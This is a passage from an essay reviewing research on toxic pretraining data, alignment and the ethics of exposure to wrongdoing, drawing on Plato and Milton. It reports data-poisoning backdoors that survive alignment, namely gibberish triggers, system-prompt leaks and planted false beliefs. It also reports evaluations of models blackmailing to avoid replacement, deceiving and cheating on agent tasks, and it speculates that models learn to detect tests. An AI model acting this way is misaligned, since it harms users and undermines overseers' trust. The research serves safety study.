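|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Unsafe output rose with every increase in the share of unsafe images in the training data. The increases were smaller at higher shares, so cutting unsafe images from 9.6% to 5% improved safety by less than 1 point, while removing the last 1.2% improved it by 4 points.

About four fifths of the 20.6% unsafe output remained when the training data contained no unsafe images, so the 1.2% of the data that was unsafe does not explain most of it. The rate was still 13.6% after the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged. They think the model can combine parts it learned from safe images into an unsafe one. Exposure to unsafe images also made a difference only under adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe images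 about 1% of the time, however many it had seen in training.

Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality, whereas filtering toxic text usually makes a language model worse at recognising toxicity. These results are hard to compare because Friedrich and colleagues did not test whether their models could recognise unsafe images, an ability image generators rarely need. A language model often has to understand abuse to respond well to someone who has received it.

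### When post-training misses the problem

Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, each with planted text making up 0.1% of the data. Three of them survived alignment:

- The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally, so ordinary testing would not have revealed it.
- A second trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. It leaked more text than a hand-written attack on clean models, except in the smallest model.
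- The third attack needed no trigger. The documents promoted one product over another, or stated a false comparison such as California being larger than Texas, and the aligned models leaned toward the planted answer whoever was asking.

The fourth attack used documents in which an assistant complied with harmful requests that included a trigger. But after alignment, the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers.

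One explanation is that the safety training taught the model to handle many harmful requests well but included nothing about gibberish, prompt leaks or the size of Texas. Zhang and colleagues suggest another, that their models may have been too weak to learn the attack. With the trigger present, the models often produced broken text instead of a clean refusal, so the planted documents had some effect. A more capable model might have learned to carry out the attack.

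Ordinary abuse most resembles the attack that failed, because safety training targets it directly. But a forum post that insults an ethnic group may also make a false claim about its crime rate or intelligence, and a model could learn the claim along with the insult. Preference training that penalises rude answers would not penalise a polite version of the claim. This is a serious possibility because planted false beliefs survived alignment, and toxicity scores would probably not detect it. None of the experiments on toxic pretraining tested the models' beliefs about the groups that the toxic text attacked.

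Post-training can also fail to repair damage unrelated to toxicity. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave finished chat models extra training on posts from Twitter, now X, followed by a short round of instruction tuning. One comparison was between short, popular posts and long posts that nobody had liked or shared. Llama 3 8B scored 57.2% on a set of difficult school science questions after training on the short, popular posts, compared with 72.1% after training on the long, ignored ones. The model trained on popular posts often no longer worked through the problem before answering.

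Its safety declined too. These are its risk scores on a standard set of harmful requests, where higher is worse:

| Training | Junk defined by length and popularity | Junk defined by content |
|---|---|---|
| No Twitter text | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Control posts | 68.0 | 83.8 |
| Junk posts | 88.8 | 84.4 |

Thoughtful posts damaged safety nearly as much as sensational ones. Short, popular posts did more harm than long, ignored ones, mainly because they were short. When the researchers separated the two factors, short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points compared with long ones, while popular posts raised it by 6.4 points compared with ignored ones. The result looks more like the damage that fine-tuning on school mathematics does to safety training than like corruption by bad content.

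The researchers then tried to repair the model with ten times as many instruction examples. On the same safety test, the best repaired version still scored 17.4 points worse than the model trained on no Twitter text. They describe the damage as persistent, but they tried only general instructions, not training aimed at safety. The models had also completed their safety training before they were trained on the posts, which reverses the normal order of development. The experiment is good evidence that developers should be careful about updating a finished model with social media text, but it provides little evidence about the effect of such text in the original pretraining data.

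### The same stories in a larger model

*Alignment Pretraining* has a similar gap between its post-training and its tests. The safety examples dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxicity, while the test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training might have removed more of the late harm if it had addressed the behaviour that was tested.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a stronger model, the size of o4-mini. After standard pretraining, one copy was trained on 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

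As expected, the model trained on good examples did best on the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, and the model trained on bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models behaved much better overall.

The pattern did not hold outside those questions. OpenAI ran seven tests in chat. One used real conversations chosen because they tended to provoke deception, and in another the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Both models with extra documents did at least as well as the third model on every test. The model trained on good examples did clearly better than the one trained on bad examples only in the blackmail test, and it did worse in a test of concern for human well-being.

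OpenAI also gave the models longer tasks in which they acted as agents, such as programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three models behaved about equally well on average across these tasks. Further reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than either set of documents did, and improved it on all the chat tests except blackmail.

This may be because both sets of documents made the models think more about AI safety, which mattered more than whether the AI in the story behaved well. OpenAI also suggests that knowing about failures might help a model learn good behaviour faster in later training, which is similar to Li and colleagues' argument. A less encouraging possibility, which OpenAI did not check, is that the documents taught the models to notice when someone was testing them.

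The harm did not spread to realistic tests, even though the study's post-training included no safety training. This is reassuring about these particular documents, but it leaves open whether safety training could remove a harm that had spread.

OpenAI may also have found so little effect because it added too little text. It says that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, but it doesn't say how many tokens its model was pretrained on. If the total was 10 trillion, the extra documents made up 0.0034% of it, and Lu and colleagues found almost no effect at more than three times that share.

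### Does it matter who misbehaves in the text?

The bad examples in *Alignment Pretraining* show an AI system misbehaving, and the researchers told the model it was an AI when they tested it. The documents Zhang and colleagues planted were conversations between a user and an assistant. Both sets of text showed the role the model would later play. People wrote the posts on 4chan, however, and a model can learn how they talk without learning that an assistant talks that way.

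Some of the less successful experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that the added text has to closely match the situations in which the model is tested. The researchers rewrote old novels to include a kind and loyal AI companion, such as one that travels with Huckleberry Finn. Adding about 880 million tokens of these stories in midtraining improved the model's choices far less than documents about the specific test situations did. Another set of stories featured a virtuous character with an invented name. When the prompt told the model that it was this character, it chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. The model trained on these stories had also been pretrained on filtered data, however, so the filtering may explain part of the improvement.

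If general portrayals of kind AI companions have little effect on how an assistant behaves, abuse between strangers on a forum might also have little effect, at least once post-training has established the assistant's role. This would help explain why 4chan text did no visible harm after alignment, while stories about misbehaving AI introduced late in training did.

The separation between roles can fail, however. Fine-tuning a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that the bad data makes it act like one of the malicious ones. Training on insecure code would then produce insults because the kind of character who writes such code on purpose also insults people.

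If this is right, toxic text in pretraining helps the model learn the malicious character, and alignment only makes that character less likely to appear. A developer might want to filter out toxic text even if training on it makes the aligned model politer in normal use. But a model can probably learn what a malicious person is like from novels, news and history, so removing abusive forum posts might not remove the character.

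The available experiments give this argument little support. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether good examples in pretraining would protect a model against emergent misalignment, and found that they did not. Several of OpenAI's chat tests measured the broad misbehaviour typical of emergent misalignment, and the model trained on bad examples did no worse on them than the model trained on none. Neither study varied the amount of toxic text, so the effect of forum abuse remains untested.

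### What happens when alignment wears off

Further training can undo alignment, as the experiments with school mathematics showed. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that when an aligned model is trained further, it tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. If so, harmful behavior learned in pretraining still matters after alignment, because further training can bring it back.

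Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well needs few bits to store it, so learning several datasets at once means dividing limited capacity among them. When new data disturbs the model, the loss of fit on each older dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same constant for every dataset

Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring more than the stiff one. *Alignment Pretraining* used about 550 billion tokens before post-training and 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of about 138 to 1. By this rule, a disturbance that worsened the fit to the pretraining text by 0.001 would worsen the fit to the fine-tuning examples by about 0.14.

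The theory leaves out the order of training. It describes a model that has compressed all the datasets together, so the same documents should have the same effect whether they come first or last in training. Lu and colleagues found a 15-point difference from order alone, so the theory is at best a rough guide.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models fine-tuned on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than those fine-tuned on fewer. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its original state. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in versions of one model pretrained on more text.

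Part of that drop must come from the unsafe answers used in fine-tuning, since a model trained to give unsafe answers will learn to give them whatever its pretraining contained. Ji and colleagues also did not vary how toxic the pretraining text was, so their results show that alignment is fragile, but not that toxic pretraining makes it more fragile.

It could still matter a great deal for the 4chan result. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO cut the toxic-trained model's score from 46.08 to 13.02, while the clean model's hardly moved, from 31.15 to 29.67. Suppose that later fine-tuning undoes a fraction f of the change in each model. The scores become

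toxic-trained: 13.02 + 33.06f

clean: 29.67 + 1.48f

The two models would be equally toxic if further training undid about 53% of each model's alignment, or 58% when measured on ToxiGen. If it undid more, the model pretrained on 4chan would be more toxic. The threshold would be lower if the model that alignment had changed more also lost a larger fraction of its alignment, as Ji and colleagues' experiments suggest it might.

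The closest evidence is more encouraging. When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school mathematics, the one pretrained on unmodified web text remained slightly safer than the one pretrained only on safe text. But that web text contained far less abuse than a mixture with 10% 4chan, and the test measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic language. Someone could settle the question with little compute by fine-tuning Li and colleagues' models on the same mathematics problems after DPO and measuring their toxicity again.

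## Does an agent have to know wrongdoing well in order to avoid it?

An agent that meets new situations, or people who try to provoke it, usually has to recognise a wrong to avoid it. It can learn to recognise the wrong without practising it, as people do by reading or watching. Ordinary pretraining doesn't separate learning about a wrong from practising it, because a language model learns about an insult by learning to predict it.

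The idea that exposure to toxic text makes a model safer rests on a general argument, which applies to people too:

1. An agent can reliably avoid a wrong only if it recognises it.
2. It can recognise the wrong only if it has met examples of it.
3. Meeting the examples does not create an inclination to commit the wrong that later training fails to remove.

Therefore, exposure makes a well-trained agent safer.

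The conclusion covers only well-trained agents, because recognising a wrong doesn't give anyone a reason to avoid it. A skilled con artist knows exactly what fraud is and commits it anyway. This is consistent with all three premises, which make recognition necessary for avoiding a wrong but not sufficient. Training must therefore also teach the agent to act on what it recognises. The models that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful answers similarly complied with harmful requests, even though their activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests.

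### Can an agent avoid a wrong it doesn't recognise?

People often do wrong without knowing it. Someone who learns English from song lyrics may repeat a slur to a stranger, despite good intentions, because they don't know what the word means. Li and colleagues had such cases in mind when they proposed adding toxic text to pretraining. They argue that toxicity often comes from speakers who are unaware of the many ways words can be toxic, so a model that knows more about toxicity might notice its own.

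An agent can avoid wrongdoing without knowing it well. A child who grows up where nobody uses slurs won't use them either, even though she couldn't pick one out of a list. Similarly, base models trained on filtered text write less abuse but are also worse at recognising it. A classifier has to recognise the abuse before training so that the model doesn't have to, much as parents choose a child's company.

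The child's innocence stops protecting her when a classmate teaches her the word and dares her to say it. Plato similarly argues in *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, that good people are easy to deceive when young because they have no pattern of wickedness in themselves to compare others with. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that, when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers, a small model pretrained on filtered text produced harmful answers more often than one pretrained on unfiltered text.

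Innocence also prevents wrongdoing only if the wrong requires something the agent lacks, which can be true of hazardous biology but isn't true of abusive language. The premise that an agent must know wrongdoing well to avoid it is therefore false as a universal rule. It is still fairly convincing for a public chatbot, which has all the words it needs to be abusive and many users who will try to make it so.

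In *Areopagitica*, a 1644 pamphlet against an order of Parliament that required a licence for every book, Milton rejects innocence for two reasons. The first concerns merit. Someone who rejects vice without knowing what it offers has only "a blank virtue, not a pure", and an Adam who could not have sinned would have been a puppet. The second is that nobody can choose well between good and evil without knowing both. Only the second matters for safety, because a developer needs a model to behave well whether or not it deserves credit.

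Milton also doubted that censors could produce innocence. He wrote that people learn bad manners in a thousand ways without books, and that removing the occasions for sin leaves the sin in place. Filtering toxic text has the same difficulty, because news reports, novels and histories also describe abuse.

### How much exposure does recognition take?

Plato gives an early version of the first two premises in his discussion of comedy in *Laws*. He argues that nobody can understand serious things without laughable ones, or either of two opposites without the other, so citizens should learn about ridiculous behaviour to avoid falling into it through ignorance, though he says they should leave the performing to slaves and hired foreigners. The wrong here is only making a fool of oneself, but the passage already separates learning about a behaviour from taking part in it.

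The *Republic* applies this separation to judges. Plato first considers doctors, who become more skilful by treating many sick people and even by having been ill themselves. Their illnesses don't impair their work, because they treat the body with the mind. But a judge governs minds with his own mind, which wrongdoing would damage. He should therefore be old and have learned about injustice late, as "an alien thing in alien souls". Milton also recommends learning about vice at second hand, and considers reading the safest way to do it.

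A language model that monitors its own writing is like the judge, because the same weights recognise abuse and produce text. A separate classifier is more like the doctor, because it outputs only a score and so can train on any amount of abuse without producing any. If a developer can rely on such a classifier to check every reply, the model itself has less need to recognise toxicity. This safeguard doesn't help when a model's weights are public, because users can remove the classifier.

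Recognizing wrongdoing also includes knowing when nothing is wrong. Plato describes a trickster who seems clever among other tricksters but stupid among honest people, because he suspects everyone. He thinks he is wise because he meets bad people more often than good ones. Someone who distrusts everyone is right about 80% of people where 80% are cheats, but only 10% where 10% are cheats. Toxicity classifiers that treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse make the same mistake. An agent needs to see harmless uses of such words as well as hateful ones.

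Experiments on language models support a weaker version of the second premise. Wang and colleagues found that toxic Reddit text improved models' recognition of toxicity and harmless Reddit text did not. But models do not need much toxic text to recognise it, since even the most strictly filtered model in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* identified ToxiGen's hateful statements almost as well as the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on general instructions also made all of Wang and colleagues' models better at recognising toxicity. No experiment has tested a model trained without any toxic text, because every filter misses some.

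### Does exposure leave an inclination behind?

Milton claims that knowledge of evil cannot corrupt a reader whose will and conscience are sound, but one of his own examples casts doubt on this. The Dutch theologian Arminius, he writes, was "perverted" by reading an anonymous tract that he had set out to refute. If Milton is right about Arminius's theology, reading as a critic did not protect him. Milton uses the case to argue that censors could not remove the most dangerous books without destroying scholarship. This argument does not depend on the books being harmless, and he accepts that children, and adults with a child's judgement, might be better off not reading them.

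People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

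The size of the effect depended heavily on what people were doing when they first saw the statement:

| Task at first reading | Effect on belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Reading or listening passively | 0.47 |
| An unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| Judging whether it was true | 0.10 |

When people judged statements as they read them, the effect was small enough to be chance, though this protection seems to fade after about two days. Warning people in advance that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Telling them afterwards which ones were false made them believe those statements less than new ones, but this result comes from only a few measurements. People who evaluate a claim as they read it seem to be less influenced by it than people who just read it.

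Repetition can make claims more believable even to content moderators, who review abusive and misleading posts for a living. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 199 moderators rated how interesting some COVID-19 headlines were, then judged the accuracy of those headlines and some new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, those who judged accuracy from the start did not find false headlines more believable after repetition. Lin and colleagues also cite press reports of moderators who came to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust after seeing posts that disputed it. Those reports are anecdotes, but they describe the kind of lasting influence that a short experiment cannot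 test.

Believing a false claim is different from wanting to abuse someone, and there is less evidence on abuse. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (2025), a systematic review, reports that bystanders who often see hateful content tend to become desensitised and intervene less. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* (2023) describes an "epidemic" model, in which people who often hear derogatory language become more likely to use it. A desensitised person may still recognise hate speech but care less about it. In that case exposure would weaken the motive to act on that knowledge, which is a problem for the third premise.

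Moderation can also harm moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one company, of whom 77% had seen hate speech at work and 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The survey can't show that the content caused the distress, because it counted only content that moderators found distressing, and people who are already unwell may find more content distressing. It also didn't measure whether moderators had become more abusive, so the distress, though a serious harm, isn't evidence that they learn to behave like the people they moderate.

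Research on inoculation against persuasion offers more support for exposure. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people who read a weak attack on a belief, together with a rebuttal, would better resist stronger attacks later. Because the treatment includes the rebuttal, its closest equivalent in pretraining is the rewritten material in *Safety Pretraining*, which explains why something is harmful, rather than unedited 4chan posts.

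### Reading an insult and rehearsing it

The comparison between people and models is weakest on the third premise. A moderator can read a thousand insults without writing any, but a model in ordinary pretraining is trained to predict the insults it reads, and so practices producing them. This is why Wang and colleagues describe next-token prediction as entangling understanding with generation.

Plato worried about this kind of rehearsal. The guardians of his ideal city must know about bad and mad people but never imitate them, "lest from the imitation they imbibe the reality". He thought that imitation continued from youth turns into habit and affects body, speech and thought. He also showed how to tell a story without imitation. Socrates, the main speaker, retells a scene from Homer's *Iliad* in which a priest prays for revenge on the Greeks, but he reports the prayer instead of speaking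 in the priest's voice. The listener still learns what the priest wanted.

Some of the training methods described earlier make similar separations. A masked loss lets a model read an insult without being trained to produce it. Rewriting turns the speech into a report, as Socrates does with the prayer. In Shao and colleagues' method, the equivalent of Plato's hired performers is a small model fine-tuned on hate speech. It helps produce the polite rewrites, so the main model never has to imitate the originals. Whether exposure creates an inclination therefore depends partly on the training objective, and a result from ordinary pretraining may not apply to a model trained with a masked loss.

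Plato's advice about timing is harder to apply to language models. His judge studies injustice late, after education has formed a good character, and Milton's reader also has a will and conscience before opening a dangerous book. A model in pretraining has no such settled character, because post-training establishes the assistant's behaviour. Even text near the end of pretraining therefore comes earlier than Plato would advise. This may be why stories about misbehaving AI did more lasting harm when they came at the end of pretraining. The schedule that worked best for Sam and colleagues after fine-tuning on mathematics was closer to Plato's order, with safe text first and lessons about harm later.

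A model also learns to write in the voices of many characters, while a person mostly develops one character, so evidence that exposure changes people is not enough to establish what it does to a model.

### Knowledge of a wrong and the disposition to commit it

Knowledge of a wrong is the ability to tell it apart from acceptable behaviour. A disposition is a tendency to commit it in certain circumstances. The experiments on toxic text measure different combinations of the two, so they test different parts of the argument:

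| Experiment | What it measures | Claim it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out toxic documents | Both | Avoiding a wrong requires recognising it | The base model recognised toxicity less well but wrote less of it |
| Adding only harmless Reddit text | Knowledge | Recognition requires exposure | Recognition did not improve |
| Adding 4chan posts, tested before alignment | Disposition | Exposure creates no inclination | The model wrote more toxic text |
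| Adding 4chan posts, tested after DPO | Disposition | Training removes any inclination | The model wrote less toxic text than the clean one |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Both | A model acts on what it recognises | The models recognised harmful requests but complied |

A low rate of toxic output is weak evidence that a model has lost its disposition to produce toxic text, because the rate depends on the prompts. Suppose a model responds abusively to 1% of ordinary prompts and 60% of hostile ones. On a test with 99 ordinary prompts for every hostile one, its average rate is about 1.6%, but an attacker who sends only hostile prompts will get abuse 60% of the time. Gehman and colleagues found a similar gap in 2020. Further pretraining made a model less likely to write toxic text without a prompt, but it could still write toxic text when prompted. They asked whether a model can ever fully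 forget toxic training data, and suggested that toxic examples might be especially memorable and so harder to unlearn.

The third premise doesn't require a model to forget how to write abuse; it concerns how easily the model might start again. Lee and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could still write abuse after DPO, but they brought the abuse back by deliberately altering the model's weights, which no ordinary user would do by accident. If harmless fine-tuning were enough to bring it back, alignment would have hidden the model's inclination to write abuse without removing it.
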